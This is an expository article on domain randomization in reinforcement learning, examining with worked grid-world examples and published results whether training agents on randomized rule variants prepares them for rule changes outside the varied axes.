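# Whether training on rule variants can prepare agents for unforeseen rule changes

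## Training over rule variants and the argument against it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. These agents tend to fit their training environment closely. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) notes that even a subtle change in how that environment works, or in what it rewards, can make them fail. A common remedy is to train one agent on many versions of the environment whose rules differ at random, in the hope that a later rule change will look like one more version. Critics argue that this prepares an agent only for the kinds of change its designers thought of.

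In the standard formulation, the environment is in some state $s$ at each step, such as the positions of all the objects on a board. The agent picks an action $a$, and the transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. A reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns each step a number. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that it picks each action in each state. Usually a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish). Many formulations also discount rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that an early success counts for more than a late one.

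An environment's rule set defines what actions do, what is allowed and what earns reward. A rule variant is a rule set that differs from another in at least one rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on a single rule set, on the assumption that the same rules will apply when the agent is used.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization replaces the single environment with a family of them. A program, the generator, draws a member of the family at random, usually once per episode, and one agent trains on all the draws. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the method, define its objective as an average of averages:

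$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\xi)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{\xi}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big]$$

The sum is the discounted return of one episode of $T$ steps, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $r_\xi$ is the reward function of environment $\xi$. The inner expectation averages that return over trajectories $\tau$, the sequences of states and actions that can arise when policy $\pi$ acts in $\xi$. The symbol $\xi$ stands for whatever distinguishes one environment from another. In robotics, this is a list of numbers such as masses and friction coefficients, and in a game with changing rules, it is the rule set. The outer expectation, which ordinary reinforcement learning lacks, averages over environments, each drawn by the generator with probability $p(\xi)$. The goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes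 $J$.

The designer supplies $p$. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. An expert picks the parts of the model they are unsure about, such as friction, and specifies a range for each, usually with every value equally likely. Each way the generator can make environments differ is an axis of variation. The support is the set of all rule sets with probability above zero under $p$, and a rule set outside it contributes nothing to $J$. Within the support, $J$ depends only on average performance, so a policy may give up performance in some environments to gain it in others, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out.

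The method developed in robotics, where practice on real hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous, and where a policy trained in simulation may depend on the simulator's errors. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated pictures that varied in textures, lighting, camera position and number of distracting objects. They reasoned that with enough variety, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". The detector was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real webcam images. This was a vision task in which the network learned from labelled pictures rather than from rewards.

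Later the same year, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. Their simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a target while 95 parameters varied, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times the default), the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. The simulator drew most parameters at the start of each episode and then held them fixed. On the real arm, the policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, while a policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 of its trials.

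By 2018 OpenAI was using the method to train a robot hand to manipulate objects. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how people in such projects first build a simulator, then calibrate it against the physical system so that its randomized versions can cover the variability of the real world. Muratore and colleagues trace the underlying idea to the Monte Carlo method, which Metropolis and Ulam described in 1949 and which computes results from repeated random sampling. They credit Nick Jakobi and others with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot, in 1995, by adding random noise to the sensors and actuators during learning. The later methods vary the simulator's own parameters.

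Friction and mass are numbers inside a fixed law of motion. Varying the rules of a game goes further, because what an action does, or what counts as winning, can change from one episode to the next. DeepMind got there in two steps. In its simulated 3D world XLand, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, varied the terrain and the players' goals, and so the reward, but kept the controls, the workings of the players' gadgets and the dynamics of movement the same. XLand 2.0, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added "production rules". When a stated condition holds, say a yellow sphere is near a black cube, the objects in the condition vanish and others appear. The transition rule itself now differed between games, and the number of possible tasks passed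 $10^{40}$. (The agent trained by meta-reinforcement learning: many tasks with repeated attempts at each, so that it learns to improve from one attempt to the next.)

Nikulin and colleagues rebuilt this scheme as a two-dimensional grid that researchers with little computing power can run. They wrote the code from scratch but borrowed the look of MiniGrid, a popular set of grid puzzles in which some goals vary but the dynamics never do. In XLand-MiniGrid, both the goals and the dynamics can change at every reset, and the agent in their experiments does not see the rules. They also supply collections of up to three million ready-made rule sets. *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (2023) notes a wider move in the field toward building rule spaces by combination. The rules can be simple. *ARM-FM* (2025), which uses XLand-MiniGrid, gives "keys open doors of the same color"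 as an example.

### A grid world with keys and doors

Take a small world of that kind. An agent starts in one room of a grid and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal square in the next room. A locked grey door stands between the rooms. Lava covers part of the floor; the shortest path crosses it and a longer one goes round. Three keys in each of four colours lie about. The generator has three axes of variation:

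| Axis of variation | Possible values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Which key colour opens the door | red, yellow, blue, green | 4 |
| What lava does | kills the agent, does nothing | 2 |
| How many keys of that colour the door needs | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

Every combination can occur, so there are 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 rule sets, each equally likely in any episode. The agent is not told which one applies. A key of the wrong colour has no effect on the door, while keys of the right colour stay in it until there are enough to open it. The other rules are fixed: a forward move covers one square, walls are solid, only keys open doors, and only the goal square gives a reward.

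With so few rule sets, we can work out $J$ by hand. Without discounting, a policy that always walks round the lava and brings up to three yellow keys to the door reaches the goal in the 6 rule sets where yellow is right and fails in the other 18, so $J = 6/24 = 0.25$. A policy that tries one key of each colour until the door accepts one, then brings more of that colour if the door stays shut, reaches the goal in all 24 and scores 1, given enough time. Training therefore favours experimenting at the door, though this requires some memory of which keys have failed.

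The probability of each rule set also matters. If the generator made lava harmless in 99 episodes out of 100, a policy that always took the short cut across it could earn a higher average discounted return than a more cautious policy, even though it would die in the episode where lava was deadly.

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) offers eleven ready-made rule changes for MiniGrid, and three of them match these axes: a different key opens the door, lava becomes harmless, and the door needs two keys instead of one. The agent in *NovGrid* learns under a single rule set, which then changes at a chosen episode. For example, the yellow key stops opening the door and the blue key opens it instead. This change is new to that agent, but an agent trained on all 24 rule sets has already opened the door with blue keys many times. Whether a rule change is new to an agent therefore depends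 as much on the generator of its training rule sets as on the change itself.

### Two meanings of "anticipate"

Anticipating a rule change through training can mean two things. Anticipation by coverage means that the changed rule set was among the training variants. For example, a door that used to open to a yellow key now opens to a blue one, and the agent has practised with blue. Anticipation by discovery means that training left the agent able to discover a rule it had never met. Suppose the agent trained with only four key colours, and the door now opens to a fifth, purple, or needs no key but opens only when the agent stands on a marked tile. An agent that tried its four colours, then tried the purple key or explored the floor, and remembered what worked would still get through.

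People easily run the two together, because an agent may have to find something out even when training covered the case. Peng and colleagues' policy received no information about the friction of the real puck. It had a memory that summarised its recent states and actions, and from these it could infer how the puck was behaving. A version without memory, trained on the same randomized simulations, reached the target in 67% of 12 real trials, against 89% with memory. The samples are small, but the gap runs the same way in simulation (83% against 91%). Still, friction and damping were quantities that the simulator had varied all along. (The line is not perfectly clean: Tobin and colleagues list gear backlash and wear among the physical effects that simulators of the time left out, and a real arm has both.)

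An agent that tries four key colours in turn is doing the same sort of search, working out which of 24 familiar rule sets it is in. Researchers call the resulting improvement in-context adaptation when it comes from the agent's memory of recent experience, with its weights unchanged. It is anticipation by discovery only when the agent finds a rule outside the support.

### The four premises

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, set out much of the case against relying on rule variants. They call the prevailing practice "anticipate-and-train": researchers collect diverse problems, add whatever novel situations they can think of, train one policy on the result and release it into a world that keeps changing. They doubt, for example, that a driving policy trained only on American data could go straight onto British roads, as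 human drivers regularly do. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Training on rule variants protects an agent only along the axes that the generator varied.
2. Rule sets multiply too fast for training to cover them.
3. Someone must choose the axes of variation beforehand.
4. Deployment in the open world brings changes on axes that nobody chose.

Therefore, training that covers rule variants cannot anticipate open-world rule changes.

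The training objective supports premise 1. Rule sets in which a forward move covers two squares have no weight in $J$, so training on the 24 rule sets would not have selected for a policy that copes with that change. Lehman and colleagues extend the point to agents that learn how to learn. They describe meta-learning as replacing a fixed set of situations with a fixed distribution of tasks, and they see no reason why the policy should generalise to qualitatively different tasks that the researcher failed to anticipate. Their claim is weaker than premise 1, because having no reason to expect success is different from knowing that the agent will fail. A conclusion that uses "cannot" needs the stronger claim.

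Premise 2 follows mostly from arithmetic. Adding ten axes with two values each would increase the number of rule sets in the grid world from 24 to 24,576. Muratore and colleagues warn that estimating the average over environments takes exponentially more work as the number of randomized parameters grows, and they give this as one reason to start with only a few.

Training on rule variants requires someone to choose beforehand what will vary. The first design decision Muratore and colleagues discuss is "which parameters should be randomized?", and Vinitsky and colleagues' expert has to name the uncertain components before training can begin. Lehman and colleagues write that in meta-learning, the researcher becomes responsible for specifying the distribution of tasks. Even in the grid world, someone had to anticipate that lava might or might not kill.

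The last premise concerns the world outside the simulator, which Lehman and colleagues say keeps changing because billions of people keep producing new products, organisations and technologies. They connect this with Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability because nobody can list the outcomes in advance. A generator needs such a list, or a procedure for producing one, before it can draw anything from $p(\xi)$. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) similarly argues that the world changes all the time in unexpected ways, and that the "unknown unknowns" are too many for statistical reasoning to be the core of an AI system. It cites what it regards as insufficient progress in robotics and self-driving cars.

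How much the argument relies on each premise depends on which sense of "anticipate" the conclusion uses. If it means coverage, premises 3 and 4 are almost enough. People choose the axes, and a change then occurs on an axis they did not choose, so the changed rule set was not among the training variants. Premise 2 adds that training may miss combinations even on the chosen axes. These premises are not enough if "anticipate" means discovery. The rule that a door opens when the agent stands on a marked tile is outside the 24 rule sets by construction. Whether the agent ever finds the tile depends on how training shaped its behaviour under rules it had not practised, and only premise 1 is about that.

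## Ways in which a rule can be new to an agent

None of the 24 rule sets includes a door that takes a purple key or a door that opens when the agent stands on a marked tile. The purple key differs from familiar keys only in colour, but no key opens the second door. Premise 1 concerns changes in features that the generator does not vary, so testing it requires a way to identify those changes.

### Four kinds of newness

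Comparing a changed rule set with the generator's three axes, value by value, gives four cases.

The mildest form of novelty is a fresh sample, meaning another draw from the generator. It lies in the generator's support, though the agent may not have met that exact rule set before. With 24 equally likely rule sets, first encounters soon become rare. After 100 episodes, the chance that a particular rule set has not come up is $(23/24)^{100}$, or about 1.4%. A generator with millions of rule sets can keep producing unseen ones for much longer.

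A combination of values that never occurred in training lies outside the support, even if each value occurred separately. This cannot happen with the original generator, because it can draw every combination. Muratore and colleagues report that most domain randomization methods draw each parameter independently, which also makes every combination possible. But suppose the designer had let the door need one, two or three keys when yellow was the right colour, and only one key when another colour was right. The agent would then have opened doors with blue keys and doors that need three keys, but never a door that needs three blue keys.

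In range extrapolation, an axis that varied in training takes a value beyond those it took there. A door that needs four keys is an example, provided the world now contains a fourth key of the right colour, since no policy could open the door with only three. The purple key also belongs here, although colours have no order and so no range in the usual sense. In robotics the step outside the range is often small. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with payloads of up to 6 kg and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, and tested it with payloads of up to 7 kg and friction coefficients from 0.04 to 6.0.

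A rule changes along a new axis when the change affects something the generator held fixed or could not express. In all 24 rule sets, the door opens as soon as it holds enough keys. No choice of colour, lava effect or number of keys can describe a rule that also requires the agent to wait beside the door for ten steps before it opens. Balloch and colleagues supply a closely similar rule change, in which the agent must issue a command such as "pick up" twice in a row before it takes effect.

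The training objective $J$ gives the same score to policies that behave alike throughout the support. For example, one policy might keep adding keys of the accepted colour until the door opens, while another does the same but gives up after three. Both reach the goal in all 24 rule sets and score 1, but only the first succeeds at the four-key door. Unseen combinations raise the same problem, because under the altered generator a policy that adds extra keys only when they are yellow also scores 1. Which of these policies training produces depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

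### Interpolation and extrapolation

The four kinds of newness largely match a scheme in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Zero-shot performance is how well an agent does in a new environment before it has practiced there. The survey calls whatever determines which version of an environment the agent is in, such as a random seed or a list of parameters, the "context". An experimenter picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and the relation between the two sets determines what the test measures.

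In their example, the training contexts vary friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or vary gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has met each value but never the two together. Friction of 0.2 is extrapolation. (The survey also defines combinatorial interpolation by the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains all the training points. The two definitions disagree here, since the point with both values at 0.5 lies outside the hull. "Unseen combination" follows the first.)

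| Kind of newness | Example in the grid world | Term in Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | Another draw from the 24 rule sets | Interpolation |
| Unseen combination | Three blue keys needed, when only yellow had ever needed more than one | Combinatorial interpolation |
| Range extrapolation | Four keys needed | Extrapolation |
| New axis | The door opens only after the agent waits | Extrapolation from a single training value |

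An analyst can treat the ten-step wait in the last row as extrapolation by adding "waiting time" to the list of parameters afterwards and noting that it was zero throughout training, which gives it a range of zero width. This works for any new axis, but only once somebody has thought of that axis.

Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to rise in roughly the order of the table. Among extrapolations, they expect new values on an unordered axis, such as the purple key, to be harder than new values on an ordered one, such as the fourth key. They see no reason why a policy from standard reinforcement learning should behave correctly at entirely unseen values. They think it would need prior knowledge, assumptions built into the network, or adaptation during use. Variety along the relevant axis should also help, so an agent that has met doors needing one, two and three keys should have a better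 chance with four than an agent that has only needed one. These expectations are based on reasoning, and experiments have to check them.

### A rule that the generator almost never draws

If the generator includes the waiting rule but draws it only once per million episodes on average, the waiting door is formally in the support. Over a million training episodes, however, the agent still has a chance of $(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or about 37%, of never meeting one. Over $N$ training episodes, the expected number with rule set $\xi$ is $N\,p(\xi)$. When that number is far below 1, the rule is new to the agent for practical purposes.

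An agent may also meet a rule in training without learning it, because failing at every waiting door lowers the average $J$ by at most a millionth of a point. Even if waiting doors appeared in one episode in a thousand, which would give the agent a thousand practice episodes in a million, complete failure would lower $J$ by at most 0.001. A learning algorithm may never pick up so weak a signal.

A designer can fix this case without inventing new rules. Kirk and colleagues allow for training procedures that change how often each context comes up, as long as they stay within the training set. Such a procedure could make the waiting door appear in one episode in ten instead of one in a million, but it could not introduce a rule that the generator cannot express.

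### A block on a track

The axes so far come from the designer's list of parameters. The agent sees only observations and rewards, not that list, so a different set of rules counts as new to it.

For example, an agent might control a block on a frictionless track. It sees the block's position and velocity and sends a motor a command $u$ between −1 and 1. The motor pushes with force $uF$, where $F$ is its full strength, so a block of mass $m$ accelerates at $a = uF/m$. The generator varies $m$ from 1 to 4 kg but does not vary $F$, because the designer did not consider that motors wear out.

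In use, the motor weakens to half its strength while pushing a 2 kg block. The acceleration becomes

$$a=\frac{u\,(F/2)}{2}=\frac{uF}{4},$$

which is exactly that of a 4 kg block with a healthy motor. From the same start, the two blocks move identically under every sequence of commands. The agent receives the same observations and so behaves in the same way. If the reward depends only on the motion, it also earns the same return. Training covered this change although nobody had listed it.

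A motor at a fraction $k$ of full strength moves a block of mass $m$ as a healthy motor would move one of mass $m/k$. A half-strength motor therefore moves a 4 kg block as a healthy motor would move an 8 kg block, which is range extrapolation. If someone connects the motor backwards, $k$ is −1, and the equivalent mass for a 2 kg block is −2 kg. No positive mass matches this, because a command to push the block right moves it left. A designer is also unlikely to include negative masses by accident. Muratore and colleagues know of no research suggesting that such physically implausible simulations are useful, and they warn that these simulations can make a simulator numerically unstable.

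The definitions therefore have to refer to what the agent experiences. Two rule sets are equivalent for an agent if, whatever the agent does, they give the same probabilities to every sequence of observations and rewards. Training covers a change if the changed rule set is equivalent to one in the support of the training distribution. The change is a new axis if no equivalent rule set can be reached by recombining the training values or extending the varied axes. Whether a change counts as range extrapolation or a new axis still depends partly on how the designer describes the rules. A designer who had listed "acceleration per unit of command" instead of mass would regard the reversed motor as a value outside the training range, but training did not cover the reversal under either description.

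Adding air drag is enough to remove such coverage. If the drag force is $cv$, where $v$ is the block's velocity and $c$ is a constant, the 2 kg block with the weak motor accelerates at $uF/4 - cv/2$ and the 4 kg block with the healthy motor at $uF/4 - cv/4$. A block with a healthy motor would need a mass of 4 kg to match the weak-motor block's first term and 2 kg to match its second, so no single mass reproduces both.

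The same ambiguity arises in real machines. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) point out in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* that a heavier quadcopter can move just like a lighter one with weaker motors. Their flight controller summarises its recent experience in eight numbers. Because many different vehicles could produce the same summary, they decode each summary into a distribution of possible quadcopters, each described by 19 parameters, instead of a single best guess. Kumar and colleagues likewise compress 17 properties of the robot and its surroundings into eight numbers, noting that some properties "could covary with identical effects on observables".

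Engineers have long known that measurements of a robot arm reveal only certain combinations of its masses and inertias, a result on which *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) relies. The number of combinations revealed also depends on the motions the robot makes, according to *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017). Similarly, an agent that always walks around the lava never finds out what lava does, so a change in the lava rule would not change its experience.

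### Novelty relative to agent and task

In 2021, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, proposed a theory that makes this dependence explicit. It compares a state of the world $w'$ with $E$, the record of all world states the agent has experienced. A function $D_T$ measures how much two states differ for the purposes of task $T$. The state $w'$ is a "world novelty" if even its closest match in the record is too different:

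$$\min_{w\in E} D_T(w,w')>\delta$$

Novelty is relative to the agent, because agents with different histories have different records $E$, and to the task, because $D_T$ and the threshold $\delta$ depend on what the task requires. If the task were only to collect keys, the waiting door would not matter. The theory's description of the world can also include probabilities, so a sharp rise in how often lava kills could count as novel even to an agent that has met both kinds of lava.

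Boult and colleagues apply a second test of the same form to what reaches the agent's sensors ("observation novelty"). They call it "agent novelty" when the agent itself cannot match its input to a familiar state or flags the input as new. Their theory can be used to judge whether a given change is novel without a procedure for generating changes. They argue that any such procedure would be incomplete, because whatever it can construct forms a closed world.

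They measure the harm from a novelty separately, as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. They illustrate the difference between novelty and harm with CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent used a fixed model of the physics to look one step ahead. When they changed the strength of the push, the agent's predictions became less accurate, so the change was new. Yet the pole stayed up just as well, except when the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it threw the pole past its limit. A sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, because it directly affects whether the agent should push left or right.

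Regret also distinguishes an agent's mistakes from impossible tasks. If the door needs four keys and the world contains three, every policy fails and has zero regret. Conversely, an agent can reach the goal and still have regret when a change makes the task easier. Balloch and colleagues use the term "shortcut novelty" for a change that shortens the best solution, such as a locked door that is now unlocked. A "barrier novelty" lengthens the best solution, and a "delta novelty" leaves its length the same. After a shortcut novelty, an agent that still fetches a key first will reach the goal later than necessary, which lowers its return only if rewards are discounted.

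In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) define a novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of who acts in them. They object to defining novelty relative to an agent because two agents could then face the "same" novelty only if their past experience were identical, which would make fair comparison nearly impossible. That is a good reason to specify benchmark changes without mentioning any agent. However, they accept that agent-relative definitions can show how prepared an agent is for new challenges, and whether training prepares agents for rule changes is a question about that preparedness.

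### Two hard cases

Suppose that one floor tile near the goal now collapses when the agent steps on it, ending the episode without reward. The tile looks like any other, and there is a way round it. Over the whole episode, this is a new axis, because no combination of colour, lava effect and number of keys makes an ordinary tile collapse. But the agent can't detect the change before the collapse, because every observation until then fits one of the 24 familiar rule sets. Two rule sets can therefore be equivalent up to step $t$ and differ afterwards, so any claim of equivalence must specify the steps it covers.

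Boult and colleagues have a category for this, "imperceptible novelty", in which the world is new but the observations are not, so the agent cannot react to the change directly. In CartPole, they imagine an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. Their measures of harm can then disagree. Stepping on the tile may have been the best action given what the agent had seen, while an onlooker who knew about the tile would call it a mistake. They use the label "nuisance novelty" for cases where the two kinds of regret differ significantly, and advise evaluators to avoid these or at least account for them. On the first attempt, discovery cannot save the agent. It survives only if it happens to take the other route. On a second attempt, an agent that remembered the collapse could go round. (A hidden change that never affects observations or rewards, such as a second, unseen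 cart, counts as a world novelty for Boult and colleagues. By the test of equivalence it is not new to the agent at all.)

The other hard case is an agent whose network first learned from a large body of text and only then trained on the 24 rule sets. The text included a description of a game in which doors open after a wait. The waiting door is still a new axis relative to the generator. It is also new relative to Boult and colleagues' record $E$, which contains the world states an agent has experienced, because reading about a waiting door does not count as experiencing one. Yet the agent may recognise the situation and wait, so the change need not be an agent novelty. Kirk and colleagues also mention descriptions of the test environments as one way to make success in them possible, and treat this as a relaxation of the strict zero-shot setting.

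A rule therefore has to be called new relative to a stated part of the agent's training. If the pretrained agent opens the waiting door, this does not refute premise 1, which is only about what practice on rule variants provides, because the agent may have got the useful information from the text. To find out what the variants contributed, an experimenter would have to compare this agent with one that read the same text but practised on a single rule set.

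## What happens when an unvaried rule changes

A comparison of three agents could test premise 1, the claim that training on rule variants protects an agent only against changes along the axes that the generator varied. All three agents have the same network and train in the grid world for the same number of episodes. The first practises on a single rule set. The second practises on all 24, in which the door opens as soon as the agent holds enough keys. The third practises on the same 24, but with a wait before the door opens that varies from episode to episode. The experimenter then takes the one rule set that all three agents practised on, makes its door open only after a wait, and measures how often each agent reaches the goal.

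Let $S_{\text{one}}$ be the success rate of the agent trained on one rule set. Let $S_{\text{fixed}}$ be the rate of the agent whose keys and lava varied while the waiting time stayed fixed, and $S_{\text{varied}}$ the rate of the agent for which everything varied. The share of the protection that carries over from the other axes is

$$T=\frac{S_{\text{fixed}}-S_{\text{one}}}{S_{\text{varied}}-S_{\text{one}}}.$$

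If premise 1 is literally true, $T$ is 0. If $T$ is 1, the designer had no need to vary the waiting time. Success rates of 10%, 25% and 85% would give $T = 15/75 = 0.2$, so varying keys and lava would have provided a fifth of the available protection.

The test needs all three agents. Without the agent trained on one rule set, the 60-point gap between the other two would show that practice with waiting matters, but not whether the rest of the variation helped. Without the agent that practised waiting, the experimenter would see a 15-point gain but couldn't tell how much more was possible.

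The experimenter also needs a change that no varied axis can imitate. A weak motor would not qualify if block weight varied in training, because it can move a block exactly as a healthy motor moves a heavier one. The training has to be repeated several times, because the same procedure can produce policies that behave alike in training and differently afterwards. Only the first episode with the new door measures zero-shot performance, since an agent with memory may work out the rule later. XLand-MiniGrid would suit this experiment because one type of rule could be withheld from training.

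### Wider ranges on six control tasks

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made the best-known early measurements in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used three versions of each of six simulated control tasks, with two or three adjustable physical parameters per task. The fixed version kept the parameters at their defaults, the random version drew each one from an interval around its default, and the extreme version drew each one from the intervals just below and just above that range. In the pendulum task, length and mass were between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5 in the extreme version.

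They trained agents for 15,000 episodes with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, and tested them on 1,000. "Interpolation" is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. "Extrapolation" combines tests where the training and test versions differed. The average success rates over five runs with feed-forward networks, which have no memory, were as follows.

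| Task | Parameters | A2C, interpolation | A2C, extrapolation | PPO, interpolation | PPO, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | push force, pole length, pole mass | 100.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% | 86.2% |
| MountainCar (push a car uphill) | push force, car mass | 84.1% | 89.7% | 84.1% | 90.2% |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link pendulum) | length, mass, moment of inertia | 72.9% | 66.6% | 72.8% | 64.9% |
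| Pendulum (hold a pendulum upright) | length, mass | 99.9% | 90.3% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah (walk on two legs) | motor power, torso density, friction | 92.0% | 40.5% | 95.0% | 38.5% |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | motor power, torso density, friction | 11.0% | 1.6% | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| Average | | 76.63% | 63.72% | 70.57% | 48.37% |

PPO's fall from 70.57% to 48.37% looks like the price of leaving the training range, but the extrapolation score does not measure that alone. It is the geometric mean of three success rates:

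$$s=\sqrt[3]{s_{DR}\,s_{DE}\,s_{RE}}$$

Here $s_{DR}$ and $s_{DE}$ come from agents trained on the fixed version and tested on the random and extreme versions, respectively. Only $s_{RE}$ comes from agents trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Two of the three factors, $s_{DR}$ and $s_{DE}$, are therefore low partly by design.

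The supplement to the study gives results for each task but combines the three rates, so $s_{RE}$ has no published value. Because no success rate exceeds 100%, $s_{RE}$ must be at least $s^3/100^2$. (This bound still holds after averaging over the five runs, because the mean of the cubes is at least the cube of the mean.) For A2C, the lower bound is 82% on CartPole and 74% on Pendulum, so on those tasks agents trained on moderate variation kept most of their success when every parameter left its training interval. For PPO on HalfCheetah, the bound is only 6%, which is too low to show whether the agents did the same.

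The extrapolation score is a geometric mean, so it is zero whenever one factor is zero. On Pendulum, PPO failed every test episode even when it was trained and tested on the fixed version, and it scored zero on extrapolation. The score would still be zero if the agents trained on the random version had done well in the extreme one. Without Pendulum, the average extrapolation scores are 58.0% for PPO and 58.4% for A2C, so the apparent difference between the algorithms almost disappears.

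In MountainCar, by contrast, agents scored higher on extrapolation than on interpolation. Packer and colleagues traced this to extreme settings that make the task easy, such as a strong push, so new values are not necessarily harder.

The larger limit for premise 1 is that all these tests extend the ranges of parameters that the random version already varied, so they measure range extrapolation. For the agents trained on the fixed version, no parameter had varied in training, so any change was of a new kind, but those agents had no practice on variants. The results therefore don't give a value for $T$.

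A policy can perform poorly even when the target environment's parameters lie within the randomized set it trained on. PPO on Hopper reached only 39.7% inside the randomized set, against 85.5% when it trained and tested on fixed values. This complicates the usual assumption, stated in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), that a policy will be able to perform in the target environment if the parameters lie within that set. The assumption also doesn't imply that a policy will fail outside the set. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a robotics overview, more cautiously expects benefits when the real system falls "within, or near" the training variations and says there is no guarantee for arbitrary conditions.

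Algorithms designed for changing environments did not reliably improve results. One of them, EPOpt, concentrates training on the tenth of episodes with the lowest reward. It raised interpolation to 85.15% and extrapolation to 59.26% when added to PPO, but mostly failed to learn the tasks when added to A2C. RL², which gives the agent a memory that lasts over two episodes, reached 46.32% and 33.54% with A2C. Packer and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to difficulty in training.

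### Leaving one axis out of training

*GzDRL* (2026), which presents a framework for training agents in the Gazebo robot simulator, comes closer to the three-agent comparison by testing two of the agents. Both learned to balance an inverted pendulum on a simulated quadrotor. One trained with fixed physics. For the other, the simulator scaled mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10% in either direction every ten episodes. Over 1,000 randomized test episodes, the fixed-physics agent earned an average reward of 440 and the other earned 643, so training on the relevant variation clearly helped. But no agent trained with one of these quantities fixed while others varied, so the comparison cannot show whether training on variation in some quantities helps when a different one changes.

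In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), the full training procedure varied soil properties, obstacle properties and the camera. The researchers then retrained the policy with one of these groups left out at a time and tested it in simulation on obstacles of several shapes. Success fell below 70% without either soil or obstacle variation, but only to about 80% without camera variation. The full procedure did best on every shape, and a policy trained with variation only in irrelevant factors, such as the obstacle's starting position, did substantially worse.

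Leaving an axis fixed in training therefore reduced this policy's performance, by an amount that depended on the axis. The figures don't give $T$, though. To isolate what carries over, a test would have to change the soil and keep the obstacles and camera at their training values. Otherwise an agent trained without soil variation also benefits from its direct practice with obstacle and camera changes, so its lead over an agent without that practice isn't evidence of transfer to new soil.

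The nearest thing to the full experiment concerns language models that use software tools. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, gave models a user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description. The model had to call the right tool with the right arguments. They then introduced 22 kinds of trouble, which fall into four groups:

- misspelt or reworded text
- decoy tools, most of them with the same name as the correct one
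- misleading information about a tool's cost or speed
- runtime errors, in which the first tool call returns a message such as a time-out and the model has to try again

Zhou and colleagues started from a three-billion-parameter model. A public version of it had already been trained with reinforcement learning on 4,000 clean examples. They used the same code and settings to train another version on nearly the same number of examples, each containing trouble from one of the first three groups. Neither version met a runtime error during this training. The table gives the accuracy of both versions and the original model. The figures for runtime errors are calculated from the published gaps.

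| Training | Clean requests | After a runtime error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Three groups of trouble, no runtime errors | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

Variation in text and tool lists made the model better at handling errors that its training examples never contained. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing 27% of the gap. But the first row shows that training on clean examples had widened the gap by nearly 8 points, while training on varied examples left it about the same as in the original model. The varied training raised accuracy after an error by 4.1 points over the original model, hardly more than the 3.5 points it added on clean requests. It seems to have prevented a loss more than it taught a new skill. Still, premise 1 rules out even this kind of protection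 on an axis that nobody varied.

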